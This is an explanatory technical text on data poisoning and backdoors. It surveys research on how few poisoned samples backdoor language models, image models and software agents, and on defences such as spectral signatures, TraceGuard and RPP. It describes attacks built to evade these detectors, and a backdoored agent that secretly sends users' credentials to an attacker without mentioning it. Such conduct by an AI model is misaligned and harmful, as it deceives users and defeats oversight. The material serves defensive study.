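*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests gradual poisoning on a detector for industrial control systems. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The operator periodically retrains the network, only on data that raised no alarm.

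The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular false signal, such as a low water reading from a full tank, which would cause the plant to keep filling the tank. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the network and the retraining schedule. The attacker could falsify sensor readings, but the controller and the detector received the same false values.

They tested two attack methods. One moves step by step from a normal signal towards the target and takes a smaller step whenever the last one would have raised an alarm. The other calculates how each poisoned signal would change the retrained network and adjusts the signal accordingly. Both had to avoid causing false alarms on clean data, so if the retrained detector flagged clean signals, the attacker had to add clean data until the alarms stopped.

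On an artificial wave that ranged from −1 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.2, the step-by-step method could get the detector to accept distortions of only up to 0.4, about twice the original threshold.

The poisoning methods failed on data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working treatment plant in Singapore. The data set has 51 sensor and equipment readings for every second and includes 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that relied on false sensor values, and the detector resisted poisoning for all ten. They left out five others because the sensors involved behaved differently in the training and test periods, and the detector could not model them well.

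One likely reason for the failures is that the readings constrain one another. The detector examines overlapping stretches of the signal, so each false reading has to agree with those before and after it. In a real plant, it should also agree with readings from related sensors, since water flowing into a tank raises the tank's level. By contrast, the attacker in the simple example had only one number to keep within limits.

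Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that neural detectors for physical systems are more robust to poisoning than those for malware or images. Their evidence comes from one kind of neural network and one testbed, and the failure of two poisoning methods doesn't rule out a better one. They worked from recorded data, without access to the plant, and had to construct each attack's starting point from the recording of that attack.

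### Trimming with a clean reference

A detector can fail even when it starts from a clean model. In the world-model attack by Hu and colleagues, a version of TRIM made the damage worse even though the defender had a reference model trained before the attack. TRIM used this model to predict the result of each recorded action, then discarded the 20% of records with the largest prediction errors.

On the walking task, a simulated humanoid scored about 866 on average with a clean model. When the data was poisoned at a rate of 10%, the humanoid scored 521 without TRIM and 183 with TRIM.

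Hu and colleagues conjecture that TRIM removed clean records. This is plausible, but a higher poisoning rate alone probably doesn't explain the result. With 500 poisoned records among 5,000, TRIM would keep 4,000, so even if it removed only clean records, the poisoning rate would rise from 10% to 12.5%. In a separate test of theirs without TRIM, the humanoid still scored 317 at a poisoning rate of 20%.

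TRIM may have done further harm by removing the clean records that are hardest to predict, which could be the ones the model most needs to learn from. Chance may also have contributed, since the scores in both conditions had standard deviations above 300 across test episodes. Running TRIM on unpoisoned data would show how much harm it does by itself.

### Breaking the circle

A defender can avoid the circularity by using information the attacker could not have influenced. The most direct source is a set of trusted records. Paudice and colleagues' filter relied on such a set. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 defence, Reject on Negative Impact, that uses trusted records differently. It trains a model on them, adds one new record, and rejects that record if the model changes too much.

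Trusted records take a lot of work to produce because somebody has to verify them. A random sample of the suspect data can't replace that verification, because at a poisoning rate of 3%, a sample of 100 records has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned record. Human reviewers can also miss poisoned records that look correctly labelled, and an attacker who gets such records into the trusted set corrupts everything that depends on it.

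The size of the trusted set also matters. With 10,000 independent features of variance 1, 1,000 trusted records locate the centre to within about 3, which is small next to a record's typical distance of 100 from the centre. But they cover at most 1,000 directions and contain no information about how clean data vary in the others. A defender with enough trusted records to cover every direction might train the model on them alone. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether defenders can use a small trusted set to stop attackers without also rejecting clean records that don't resemble it.

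A defender can also freeze the detector at a point when they believe the data were clean. An attacker can then no longer move it gradually, but it will raise more false alarms as normal behaviour changes. A defender can keep a frozen copy alongside one that continues to learn. If the learning detector's centre moves by 0.1 a week, each retraining looks harmless, but comparing it with the frozen copy shows a total shift of 1 after ten weeks. The comparison shows that something has changed, but not whether an attacker caused it. As the world-model study shows, a frozen reference also can't catch an attack designed to stay within its normal errors.

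Provenance data shows who supplied each record and when, so the defender can judge suppliers as well as individual records. If no supplier may contribute more than 1% of the data, an attacker who controls one supplier can't poison more than that. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the defender can remove all its records, including those that looked normal.

The defender has to collect this information from the start, and it is only as reliable as the identities attached to it. Koh and colleagues note that injecting data can be as easy as creating a new user account, in which case one attacker can pose as many suppliers. They also describe a 2008 method by Cretu and colleagues that uses each record's arrival time and assumes that an attack is confined to short periods. An attacker who poisons the detector gradually would violate that assumption.

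## How few poisoned samples a backdoor needs

An attacker who wants to degrade a model's overall performance has to outweigh the clean data, so the number of poisoned records needed grows with the training set. A backdoor needs far fewer, because the model only has to learn a response to a pattern that almost never appears in clean data. Training on clean data therefore does little to undo that response.

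In the earlier regression example, 10 poisoned records among 100 clean ones raised the slope by 0.3. With 10,000 clean records, an attacker needs 1,000 poisoned ones at the same distance from the line to raise the slope by the same amount.

Now suppose each record has a second feature, the trigger, which is 0 in every clean record and 1 in every poisoned one. The k poisoned records have a label of 10 and a zero in the original feature. Training picks the trigger's weight v to minimize

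k(10 − v)² + λv²

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The clean records drop out, because their trigger feature is zero. The best weight is

v = 10k / (k + λ)

If λ is 10, then 10 poisoned records give the trigger a weight of 5, and 90 give it a weight of 9. These weights are the same whether there are 100 clean records or 100 million.

The result depends on the trigger being absent from clean data. If m clean records with ordinary labels contain it, the weight falls to about 10k/(k + λ + m). With 90 such records, it would fall from 9 to 4.7. A pattern that appears in a fixed share of clean records makes a poor trigger in a large data set, because m grows with the data set. The learner could also weaken the backdoor by increasing the penalty in proportion to the amount of data.

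### 250 documents at every scale

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested whether large language models behave the same way. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 training tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and ran each combination three times.

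The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if it raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
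|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In this table, the larger models are trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, with the smallest run using 6 billion tokens. The 250 documents still worked, although the amount of data varied only fourfold at each model size.

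A second experiment used Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more samples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of samples the model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, the number of poisoned samples predicts success because, at low poisoning rates, it nearly equals the number of those updates.

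Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned samples. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their small test on Pythia, further training on examples that contradicted the backdoor brought its success rate close to zero. They describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive, since some researchers have found backdoors that survive safety training, particularly in larger models. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant in larger models.

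### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific data set. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned samples whether the data set had 1,000 samples or 100,000. The model kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

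The results were much the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, with the language-switching backdoor. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. At the largest size, 90 samples are less than 0.1% of the data.

In fine-tuning, the required number rises slightly with data set size. According to the curve the researchers fitted to the Llama results, a data set 100 times larger needs only three or four more poisoned samples. They caution that other equations would fit about as well, so the curve is stronger evidence that the growth is slow than that it follows this particular equation.

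How strongly the model learned from each sample mattered much more. Lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore constant only for a given training procedure.

### What a constant count does to a detector

If the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the base-rate problem gets worse as the clean corpus grows. Suppose clean documents average 1,000 tokens, so the smallest and largest models in the table train on 12 million and 260 million clean documents. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the 250 poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones.

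| | 12 million clean documents | 260 million clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Clean documents flagged | 120,000 | 2.6 million |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1 in 530 | 1 in 11,600 |
| False positive rate at which half the alarms are right | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |

The corpus grew by a factor of about 22, so the defender has to cut the false positive rate by the same factor to keep the same precision. Poisoning also becomes harder to detect from the total number of alarms, because the 225 extra alarms fall from 0.65 to 0.14 times the chance variation in that total.

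A defender who deletes every flagged document without reading it avoids much of this problem. At either scale, the filter leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments. The attacker can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 survive, but that is ten times as many as the attack needs without the filter, whatever the size of the corpus.

This assumes the filter catches each poisoned document independently. Documents from one attack are usually similar, so a real filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

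### From 23 examples to 1,000

Two studies from 2026 found very different thresholds. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) fine-tuned AI agents that carry out software tasks by running commands. When the system date reached a chosen year, a backdoored agent also ran a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning it in its reply.

To find out how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when nearly half the training data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

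Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customize a model. The adapters were supposed to make a model with 1.5 billion parameters recognize malicious prompts, but the backdoor made the model label those prompts harmless when they contained a trigger phrase. With 546 clean examples in the training set, ten poisoned examples had almost no effect, 15 gave an average success rate of 31%, and 23 gave 92%. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed.

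| Study | Backdoor behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 (100 failed) | 0.00016% to 0.007% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | Under 0.1% to 5% or more |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden command | About 1,000 (none below 750) | 24% to 56% |
| Lelle | Wrong one-word label | 23 (10 failed) | 4% |

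Part of the difference comes from how many times the model trains on each example. Lelle's training made between five and six passes through the small data set, so 23 poisoned examples gave the model about 130 exposures. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo on each sample only once.

The agent also had a harder behaviour to learn. It had to write a complete command alongside the correct one, whereas Lelle's adapter only had to change a single word. The agent's trigger was probably harder to learn too. Each poisoned conversation copied a clean one but changed the year and added the extra command. Every clean example therefore also contained a date and taught the agent to behave normally, so clean data offered some resistance, in the earlier formula's terms. Lelle's trigger was an unusual phrase, which the model could pick out more easily.

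The attack's success also depends on the model's size, the adapter's rank and the trigger phrase. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller model, but gave Lelle a 58% success rate on a version with 7 billion parameters. Halving the adapter's rank, which limits how much the adapter can change the model, reduced the success rate with 25 examples from 100% to 53%. A different trigger phrase gave 79%.

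A count from one study therefore can't serve as a safety limit in another. Within a single setup, the number of poisoned examples predicts success better than their share of the data does, because each one pushes the model towards the backdoor while most clean examples push in unrelated directions. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped their runs by the poisoned share, they found no steady trend in success. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence because they varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, compared with fourfold in Pallakonda and colleagues' runs. Lelle's threshold comes from one clean data set, so it can't show whether the count or the share matters.

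Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A defender could not have told from the training loss which models had a working backdoor.

### When one record is enough

A single record, if extreme enough, can install a backdoor in a simple model. Earlier proofs of this assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can succeed knowing only the size of the training set, a limit on how far clean records lie from zero, the range of the model's outputs and the training procedure.

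Take a linear classifier and a direction in which every clean record is zero, such as a pixel that is always black. The attacker adds one record at distance r in that direction, with the label +1. Training then picks the weight v in that direction to minimize

½v² + C × max(0, 1 − rv)

where C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. Until the model fits the record, meaning that its score rv reaches 1, the second term pulls v up to Cr. The score is then Cr², so the model fits the record if

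r > 1/√C

The attack's requirements do not depend on the number of clean records. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the same pattern to any input, which pushes its score above zero.

With k copies of the record, the condition becomes kr² > 1/C, so an attacker who halves the distance r needs four times as many copies. This may partly explain why attacks on language models take hundreds of documents, since an attacker can't make a sentence ten times as strong the way they can multiply a number by ten.

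Most attackers won't know of an unused direction, so Peinemann and colleagues also analyse one chosen at random. Clean records now push back. Let τ be the largest cosine between the poisoned record and any clean one, which measures how far they point the same way. Each of the n clean records can reduce v by at most CτR, so v is at least C(r − nτR), and the model is certain to fit the record if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

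With 1,000 clean records, τ = 0.1, and R = C = 1, the poisoned record has to lie 100 times as far out as the most distant clean one, so a distance filter would easily catch it.

That is a worst case, in which every clean record counteracts the backdoor as strongly as possible. In real data most of these effects should cancel out, and much smaller records worked in the experiments. One poisoned record gave the attacker complete success on the classification data sets, with both linear models and small neural networks. In three of the seven data sets tested, including a set of spam messages and CIFAR-10, the record was no larger than the largest clean one. But on CIFAR-10, the pattern the attacker had to add at test time was about four times that size.

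The proof for neural networks needs more conditions. It covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, and the layers must be very wide and have no constant terms. Training must keep the weights within a limited distance of their random starting values, and the attacker must know how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned record. Models trained in practice often break these conditions, so the proof does not show that one document could backdoor a language model.

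Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave out stealth. They did not test whether the poisoned record would pass a sanitization filter or an anomaly detector, and they call attacks that provably pass such checks an open problem. A linear model poisoned in the unused direction makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one, but the record has a value that no clean record has, so a simple check of each feature's range would find it. Peinemann and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a random direction might escape notice in text and video because such data vary so much.

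### Over-poisoning and under-poisoning

An attacker may want to use more poisoned records than the minimum, because a defender can try to repair the model after training. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argued that adding poisoned records makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They also argued that earlier studies made defences look weaker than they were, because they usually measured removal and detection separately.

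They define each property through a game between attacker and defender.

- Robustness: the defender collects n clean and m poisoned images, filters them if they wish, and trains a model. They then repair the model with a small set of trusted images. The result is the repaired model's accuracy on clean images, together with the backdoor's remaining success rate.
- Detectability: someone trains one model on n clean and m poisoned images and another on n + m clean ones, then flips a coin to decide which to hand over. The defender has the model and some trusted images, but no training data, and must say whether the model is poisoned.

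In the first game, a defender could remove the backdoor by erasing the model, so Lukas and Kerschbaum required that repair lower accuracy by no more than two percentage points. They counted the backdoor as removed if its success rate fell to 5% or less. For the second game, they reported the probability that a poisoned model gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one, which is 0.5 for a defender who guesses at random.

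The next table gives their results for a backdoor triggered by a small visible patch. ImageNet contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data | Poisoned images | Backdoor success before repair | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

The number of poisoned images had a smaller effect on repair. On CIFAR-10, removing a backdoor made with 10 poisoned images lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing one made with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. The defender used trusted images equal to 1% of the training set. On ImageNet, the patch backdoor still succeeded 20% of the time after repair with the same share of trusted images, and the defender needed 2.5% to bring the success rate down to 4%.

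On CIFAR-10, detectability hardly rose once the backdoor worked almost every time, so the attacker could add more poisoned images and gain robustness with little extra risk of detection. An attacker who controls the training process as well as the data can avoid the trade-off between robustness and detectability almost entirely. Lukas and Kerschbaum built such an attack, which kept a success rate of at least 75% after repair with a detectability of no more than 0.66. Among attacks that only poisoned data, they found none that was both robust and hard to detect.

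Lukas and Kerschbaum's figures also limit how far the constant-count result carries over to images, since 100 poisoned images had far less effect on ImageNet than 5 had on CIFAR-10. The comparison is confounded, because the two experiments also differed in number of classes, image size and whether the model was pretrained. Lukas and Kerschbaum never varied the number of clean images on its own, and they cite mixed results from earlier work that did.

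Both 2026 studies fit the claim about detection. Lelle tested adapters by trying many phrases on each and checking whether any unexpectedly changed the answers. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector caught 25 or 26 of 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic used, and flagged none of the four clean ones. The adapters it missed all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor, and it caught every adapter with 20 or more.

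Pallakonda and colleagues found that too much poison also exposes a backdoor by making it fire without its trigger. The backdoor fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of 36 models trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones, but in only 7 of 27 models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. The share of poisoned data therefore affects how well the backdoor stays hidden, rather than whether it installs. An attacker who publishes the whole model can easily keep that share low by adding clean examples.

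Neither study tested repair. The closest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who fine-tuned poisoned Llama models on up to 100,000 clean samples. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. But that much clean training may remove weak and strong backdoors alike, so the experiment doesn't show whether strong ones would last longer with less of it.

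## Finding backdoor samples by content or by the model's internal features

A defender can look for backdoor samples in two ways before the final training run. A content-based detector scores each record, for example by how strange its text is or how badly its label fits. To use a feature-based detector, the defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then checks whether the records of any class form separate groups in the model's internal features. Content-based detectors tend to miss poisoned records that look like normal data. Feature-based detectors can catch some of these records through their effect on the model, but usually only if there are enough to form a visible group.

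### Scoring the content

The simplest content score for text is perplexity. A string of random characters makes the text around it much less predictable, so a perplexity filter will catch it, but a trigger that reads naturally hardly changes the score. Text anomaly detectors instead learn from many examples what normal text looks like. Label-consistency checks compare a record's content with its label and flag mismatches, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "fish". These checks are little help against clean-label poisoning, where the label is correct.

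Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compared several filters on 19 attacks against models that learn from images paired with text. One filter uses CLIP, a public model that measures how well an image matches a caption. It caught 37% of the poisoned records on average, with 97% caught in a simple backdoor attack that used a visible patch and none in two other attacks. A filter called VDC, which looks for inconsistencies between the image and the text, caught 47% on average but also removed 23% of the clean data.

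Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters that use only the text. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a set of mathematics questions and answers. The poisoned examples were meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal other users' training data. This is not a conventional backdoor, but a filter faces the same task. Furukawa and Oprea applied each of three anomaly detectors to the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, and also had a language model judge each pair, making ten settings in total.

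Five of the ten settings found no poisoned examples (the paper says "most", but its results show five). The best setting applied a detector called CVDD to the responses and had an F1 score of 0.378, the harmonic mean of its 37% precision and 39% detection rate. The language model caught only 4% of the poisoned examples, and its precision of 2% was no better than flagging at random. Another detector caught 40% of the poisoned instructions, also with a precision of 2%. This is probably two of five distinct texts, because the researchers removed duplicates first and let each anomaly detector flag only about 100 examples.

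That 2% limit matched the true poisoning rate, which a real defender would not know. Even with this advantage, the best filter would leave about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data, which is enough for some fine-tuning backdoors to work.

### Spectral signatures

Before a neural network chooses a label, it turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal features. If the model has learned a backdoor, it gives a poisoned record the target label because of the trigger, so the record's features should differ from those of ordinary records with that label. Tran, Li and Madry used this difference in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender proceeds as follows:

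1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the records with one label and collect their features from a layer near the model's output.
3. Subtract the average and find the direction in which the features vary most.
4. Score each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new model on the rest.

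This is essentially the variance check from robust statistics, applied to features rather than raw data. It works only if the poisoned records create more variance than the clean records naturally have.

As in that check, if a share e of a class is poisoned and lies an average distance a from the clean records, and both groups have variance 1 along the line between them, the variance of the whole class along that line is

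1 + e(1 − e)a²

Clean features also vary more in some directions than in others, for example because some photographs are darker. If the largest natural variance is 4, the defender finds the poisoned direction only when e(1 − e)a² is more than 3. For small e, e(1 − e)a² is roughly ea², the poisoning rate times the squared separation.

| Poisoned share of the class | Separation | Variance along the poisoned direction | Larger than the natural 4? |
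|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10.0 | yes |
| 5% | 10 | 5.8 | yes |
| 1% | 10 | 2.0 | no |
| 1% | 20 | 5.0 | yes |
| 10% | 5 | 3.3 | no |

In the third row, a class of 5,000 records contains 50 poisoned ones that lie ten standard deviations from the rest. A defender could pick out all of them by looking along the direction that separates the two groups, but the method picks the natural direction, where the poisoned records look ordinary. If the defender then removes the 75 highest-scoring records, about one will be poisoned and the other 74 will be unusual clean records. At a separation of three standard deviations, the method fails at any poisoning rate, because e(1 − e)a² is at most 2.25, which it reaches when half the class is poisoned.

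The separation the defender needs depends on the poisoned share of the class, not of the whole data set, and this often helps the defender. If an attacker poisons 1% of a data set with ten equal classes and gives all the poisoned records the same label, they make up about 9% of that class. But 250 poisoned records in a million would make up only 0.25% of the class, and the separation would have to be about 35. If a backdoor needs the same number of records however large the data set is, the required separation grows with the square root of the data set's size.

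A defender would do better if they could first rescale the features so that the natural variance was 1 in every direction. With 5,000 records and 512 features, chance alone would then raise the largest variance to about 1.7, and the 50 records in the third row would stand out. SPECTRE, a 2021 method by Hayase and colleagues, uses robust statistics to estimate the natural variation from the suspect data.

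Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the same features but divides each class into two groups and treats an unusually small or distinct group as suspect. It has similar limits. A standard clustering algorithm divides the records to minimise the average squared distance between each record and the centre of its group. Separating the poisoned records reduces this average by e(1 − e)a², while splitting the clean records in half along their natural direction, which has variance 4, reduces it by about 2.5. When poisoned records are rare or close to the clean ones, the algorithm therefore splits the clean data and leaves poisoned records in both halves.

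### Attacks that reduce the separation

Later attacks were designed to make the features of poisoned records resemble those of clean ones. Tan and Shokri presented one in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2020), and Qi and colleagues others in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023). *RPP* includes two of Qi and colleagues' attacks in a comparison of detectors on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class is twice the size of its smallest. The table gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

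| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 56% / 1% | 56% / 16% | 97% / 3% |
| Adaptive patch | 12% / 3% | 21% / 17% | 87% / 5% |
| Adaptive blend | 16% / 4% | 21% / 13% | 87% / 11% |

Activation clustering did little better than chance on the adaptive patch, since it flagged clean records almost as often as poisoned ones.

Despite the smaller separation, these attacks all still worked more than 90% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen settings that would reach this level, so the attacks may have had other disadvantages, such as needing more poisoned records.

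Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, also found little loss in attack success. They used Qi and colleagues' approach to adapt a clean-label attack. Without a defence, the three adapted versions succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time, compared with 94% for the original. A backdoor can therefore work without the separation that these detectors measure.

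### TraceGuard and what an attack cannot give up

Li and colleagues start from the properties that an attack does need. A few poisoned records can change a model trained on mostly clean data only if they push it in the same direction. Let ΔJ be the amount by which they strengthen the target behaviour, and κ the smallest increase that counts as success. Li and colleagues write

ΔJ = R + e × (sum of I(z))

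Here, e is the poisoning rate, z is a pattern that poisoned records share, such as a trigger, and I(z) is the combined influence of the records with that pattern. R contains everything the approximation leaves out. If there are m patterns and R is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, then a successful attack must have at least one pattern with

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (e × m)

Halving the poisoning rate therefore doubles the influence the strongest pattern must have. A pattern can have that much influence only if it is common among the poisoned records, if the records containing it together have a strong effect on the model, or both.

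A defender can't measure this influence before training, so TraceGuard uses six indirect signs. It first converts every image and text into vectors with public pretrained models and finds each record's nearest neighbours. Two of the signs measure whether records with similar images have similar texts, and vice versa. Two more measure how far the image and text neighbourhoods disagree. For example, an attacker who repeats one phrase across unrelated pictures creates records with similar texts but dissimilar images. The last two signs measure how often a phrase recurs in the data and whether deleting it makes a text fit better with the texts of similar images.

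Each of these signs can also appear in clean data, so TraceGuard combines the six into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each record in the top 10%. It selects a group of records with high counts, then adjusts the group based on shared phrases or sudden drops in the scores. The size of the group depends on the data, so the defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate.

TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones across the 19 attacks. After retraining, 13 of the attacks had success rates of 1% or less. In a separate comparison on five attacks, the full method, which uses a flexible group size, left success rates of at most 3.2%, while a version that always removed 5% of the data left rates between 59% and 100%.

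Removing most of the poisoned records did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of them in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate was 94% afterwards, compared with 93% before. Removing all of them lowered the success rate to less than 2%. One would expect this if a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned records and the attacker has supplied many more.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the text reduced the detection rate to 1%. But these changes also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%, as the theory predicts. Adapting another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, worked better for the attacker. With more varied text, TraceGuard caught only 13% of the poisoned records, and the success rate after filtering rose from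 1.6% to 16.5%, just over half of the 31% that the original attack achieved without a defence.

TraceGuard missed the poisoned records when they were rare, at all four tested rates between zero and 5%. Li and colleagues conclude that adjusting the amount removed can't help when the poisoned records can't be identified from the six signs.

The rule for choosing the first group may contribute to this failure. It subtracts 2 from a group's contrast, which is the difference between the average counts inside and outside the group, and multiplies the result by the group's share of the data. The contrast can't exceed 5, so a group containing 0.5% of the data scores at most 0.015, while a group containing 10% scores 0.02 with a contrast of only 2.2. The rule therefore favours large groups, and the later adjustments have to recover the small ones.

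TraceGuard also removes records from unpoisoned data. It discarded between 5% and 10% of the data when it came from a single source, and 20% when it came from a mixture of sources.

### RPP and stability under noise

RPP tests each record separately, so it doesn't need a group. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image three times, and scores the image by how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A low score is suspicious because a strong trigger tends to keep the prediction fixed despite the noise. The defender sets the threshold at roughly the fifth-lowest score among 100 trusted clean images.

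The paper also gives a trigger size, measured in the L2 norm, above which it says detection is guaranteed:

σ × (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that the model gives the target label to the triggered image, and ζ is an upper limit on the record's score, which the researchers estimate by the threshold. The remaining value, q, is an upper limit on how often the model gives the target label to the same image with noise but no trigger. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. If σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the size is 0.23.

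However, the proof shows only that a record scoring at most ζ must have a trigger at least this large, not that every trigger of this size produces a low score. Under the paper's assumptions, RPP therefore can't detect smaller triggers, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will detect larger ones. The size also depends heavily on the threshold, which can fall to about 0.001 in very unbalanced data. With the other values unchanged, this raises the size in the example to 2.5.

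The evidence for RPP's detection rate thus comes from its experiments, and it is fairly strong. For patch triggers of size 0.8 or more, RPP caught between 84.5% and 100% of poisoned records across four image data sets and several degrees of class imbalance. The theory limits the false positive rate to about 6% on average, but it reached 31% in some tests. One possible reason is that the preliminary model had trained on the clean images under inspection but not on the trusted ones. Its predictions would then be more stable on the inspected images, which would make those images look more like poisoned records.

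The researchers tested two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. In the first, the attacker used triggers smaller than 0.8 and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to keep the success rate above 90%. RPP still caught 99.7% of the poisoned records when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. In the second, the attacker tried to make predictions on poisoned records less stable, which reduced the detection rate to 90% with balanced classes and 60% with the most unbalanced ones. The researchers did not test an attacker who could tamper with the trusted images.

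RPP should handle low poisoning rates better than methods that look for groups, provided that the preliminary model has learned the backdoor. But suppose 0.3% of a data set of 50,000 images, or 150 images, were poisoned. If RPP caught all 150 with a false positive rate of 5.9%, the lowest in its main tests on CIFAR-10, it would also flag about 2,900 clean images, so only about 5% of the images it flagged would be poisoned.

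### Splitting the data with CLIP

Xu and colleagues combine a content score with a score from a model trained on the suspect data. The first measures how unlikely each image's label is according to CLIP, which exposes poisoned records with wrong labels. The second measures how unlikely the label is according to the suspect model early in training. A low second score is suspicious because a model often learns a trigger faster than it learns natural features. This can expose clean-label poisoning, which the CLIP score would miss.

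The defender flags the 10% of records with the highest CLIP scores and the 10% with the lowest scores from the suspect model. Records well away from both extremes form a clean set. The defender then trains the model further on the clean set while making it unlearn the flagged records' labels, using CLIP's predictions to guide what it learns instead.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised accuracy on clean images by 1.5 percentage points. It failed against one attack on a set of photographed house numbers, where the success rate stayed at 100%. CLIP recognized only 13% of those images correctly, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Two other attacks on the same images largely failed because the second score still worked.

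The method comes with a conditional guarantee about how many poisoned records the defender will flag. Suppose each mislabelled poisoned record has at least a 95% chance of landing in CLIP's suspicious tenth. With n such records, the chance that the defender flags less than 85% of them is at most

exp(−2n × 0.1²)

This is practically zero for 2,500 poisoned records, 0.7% for 250, and 37% for 50. The guarantee is therefore weakest for attacks that use very few records. It also holds only if the scores separate poisoned records from clean ones, which is the hard part.

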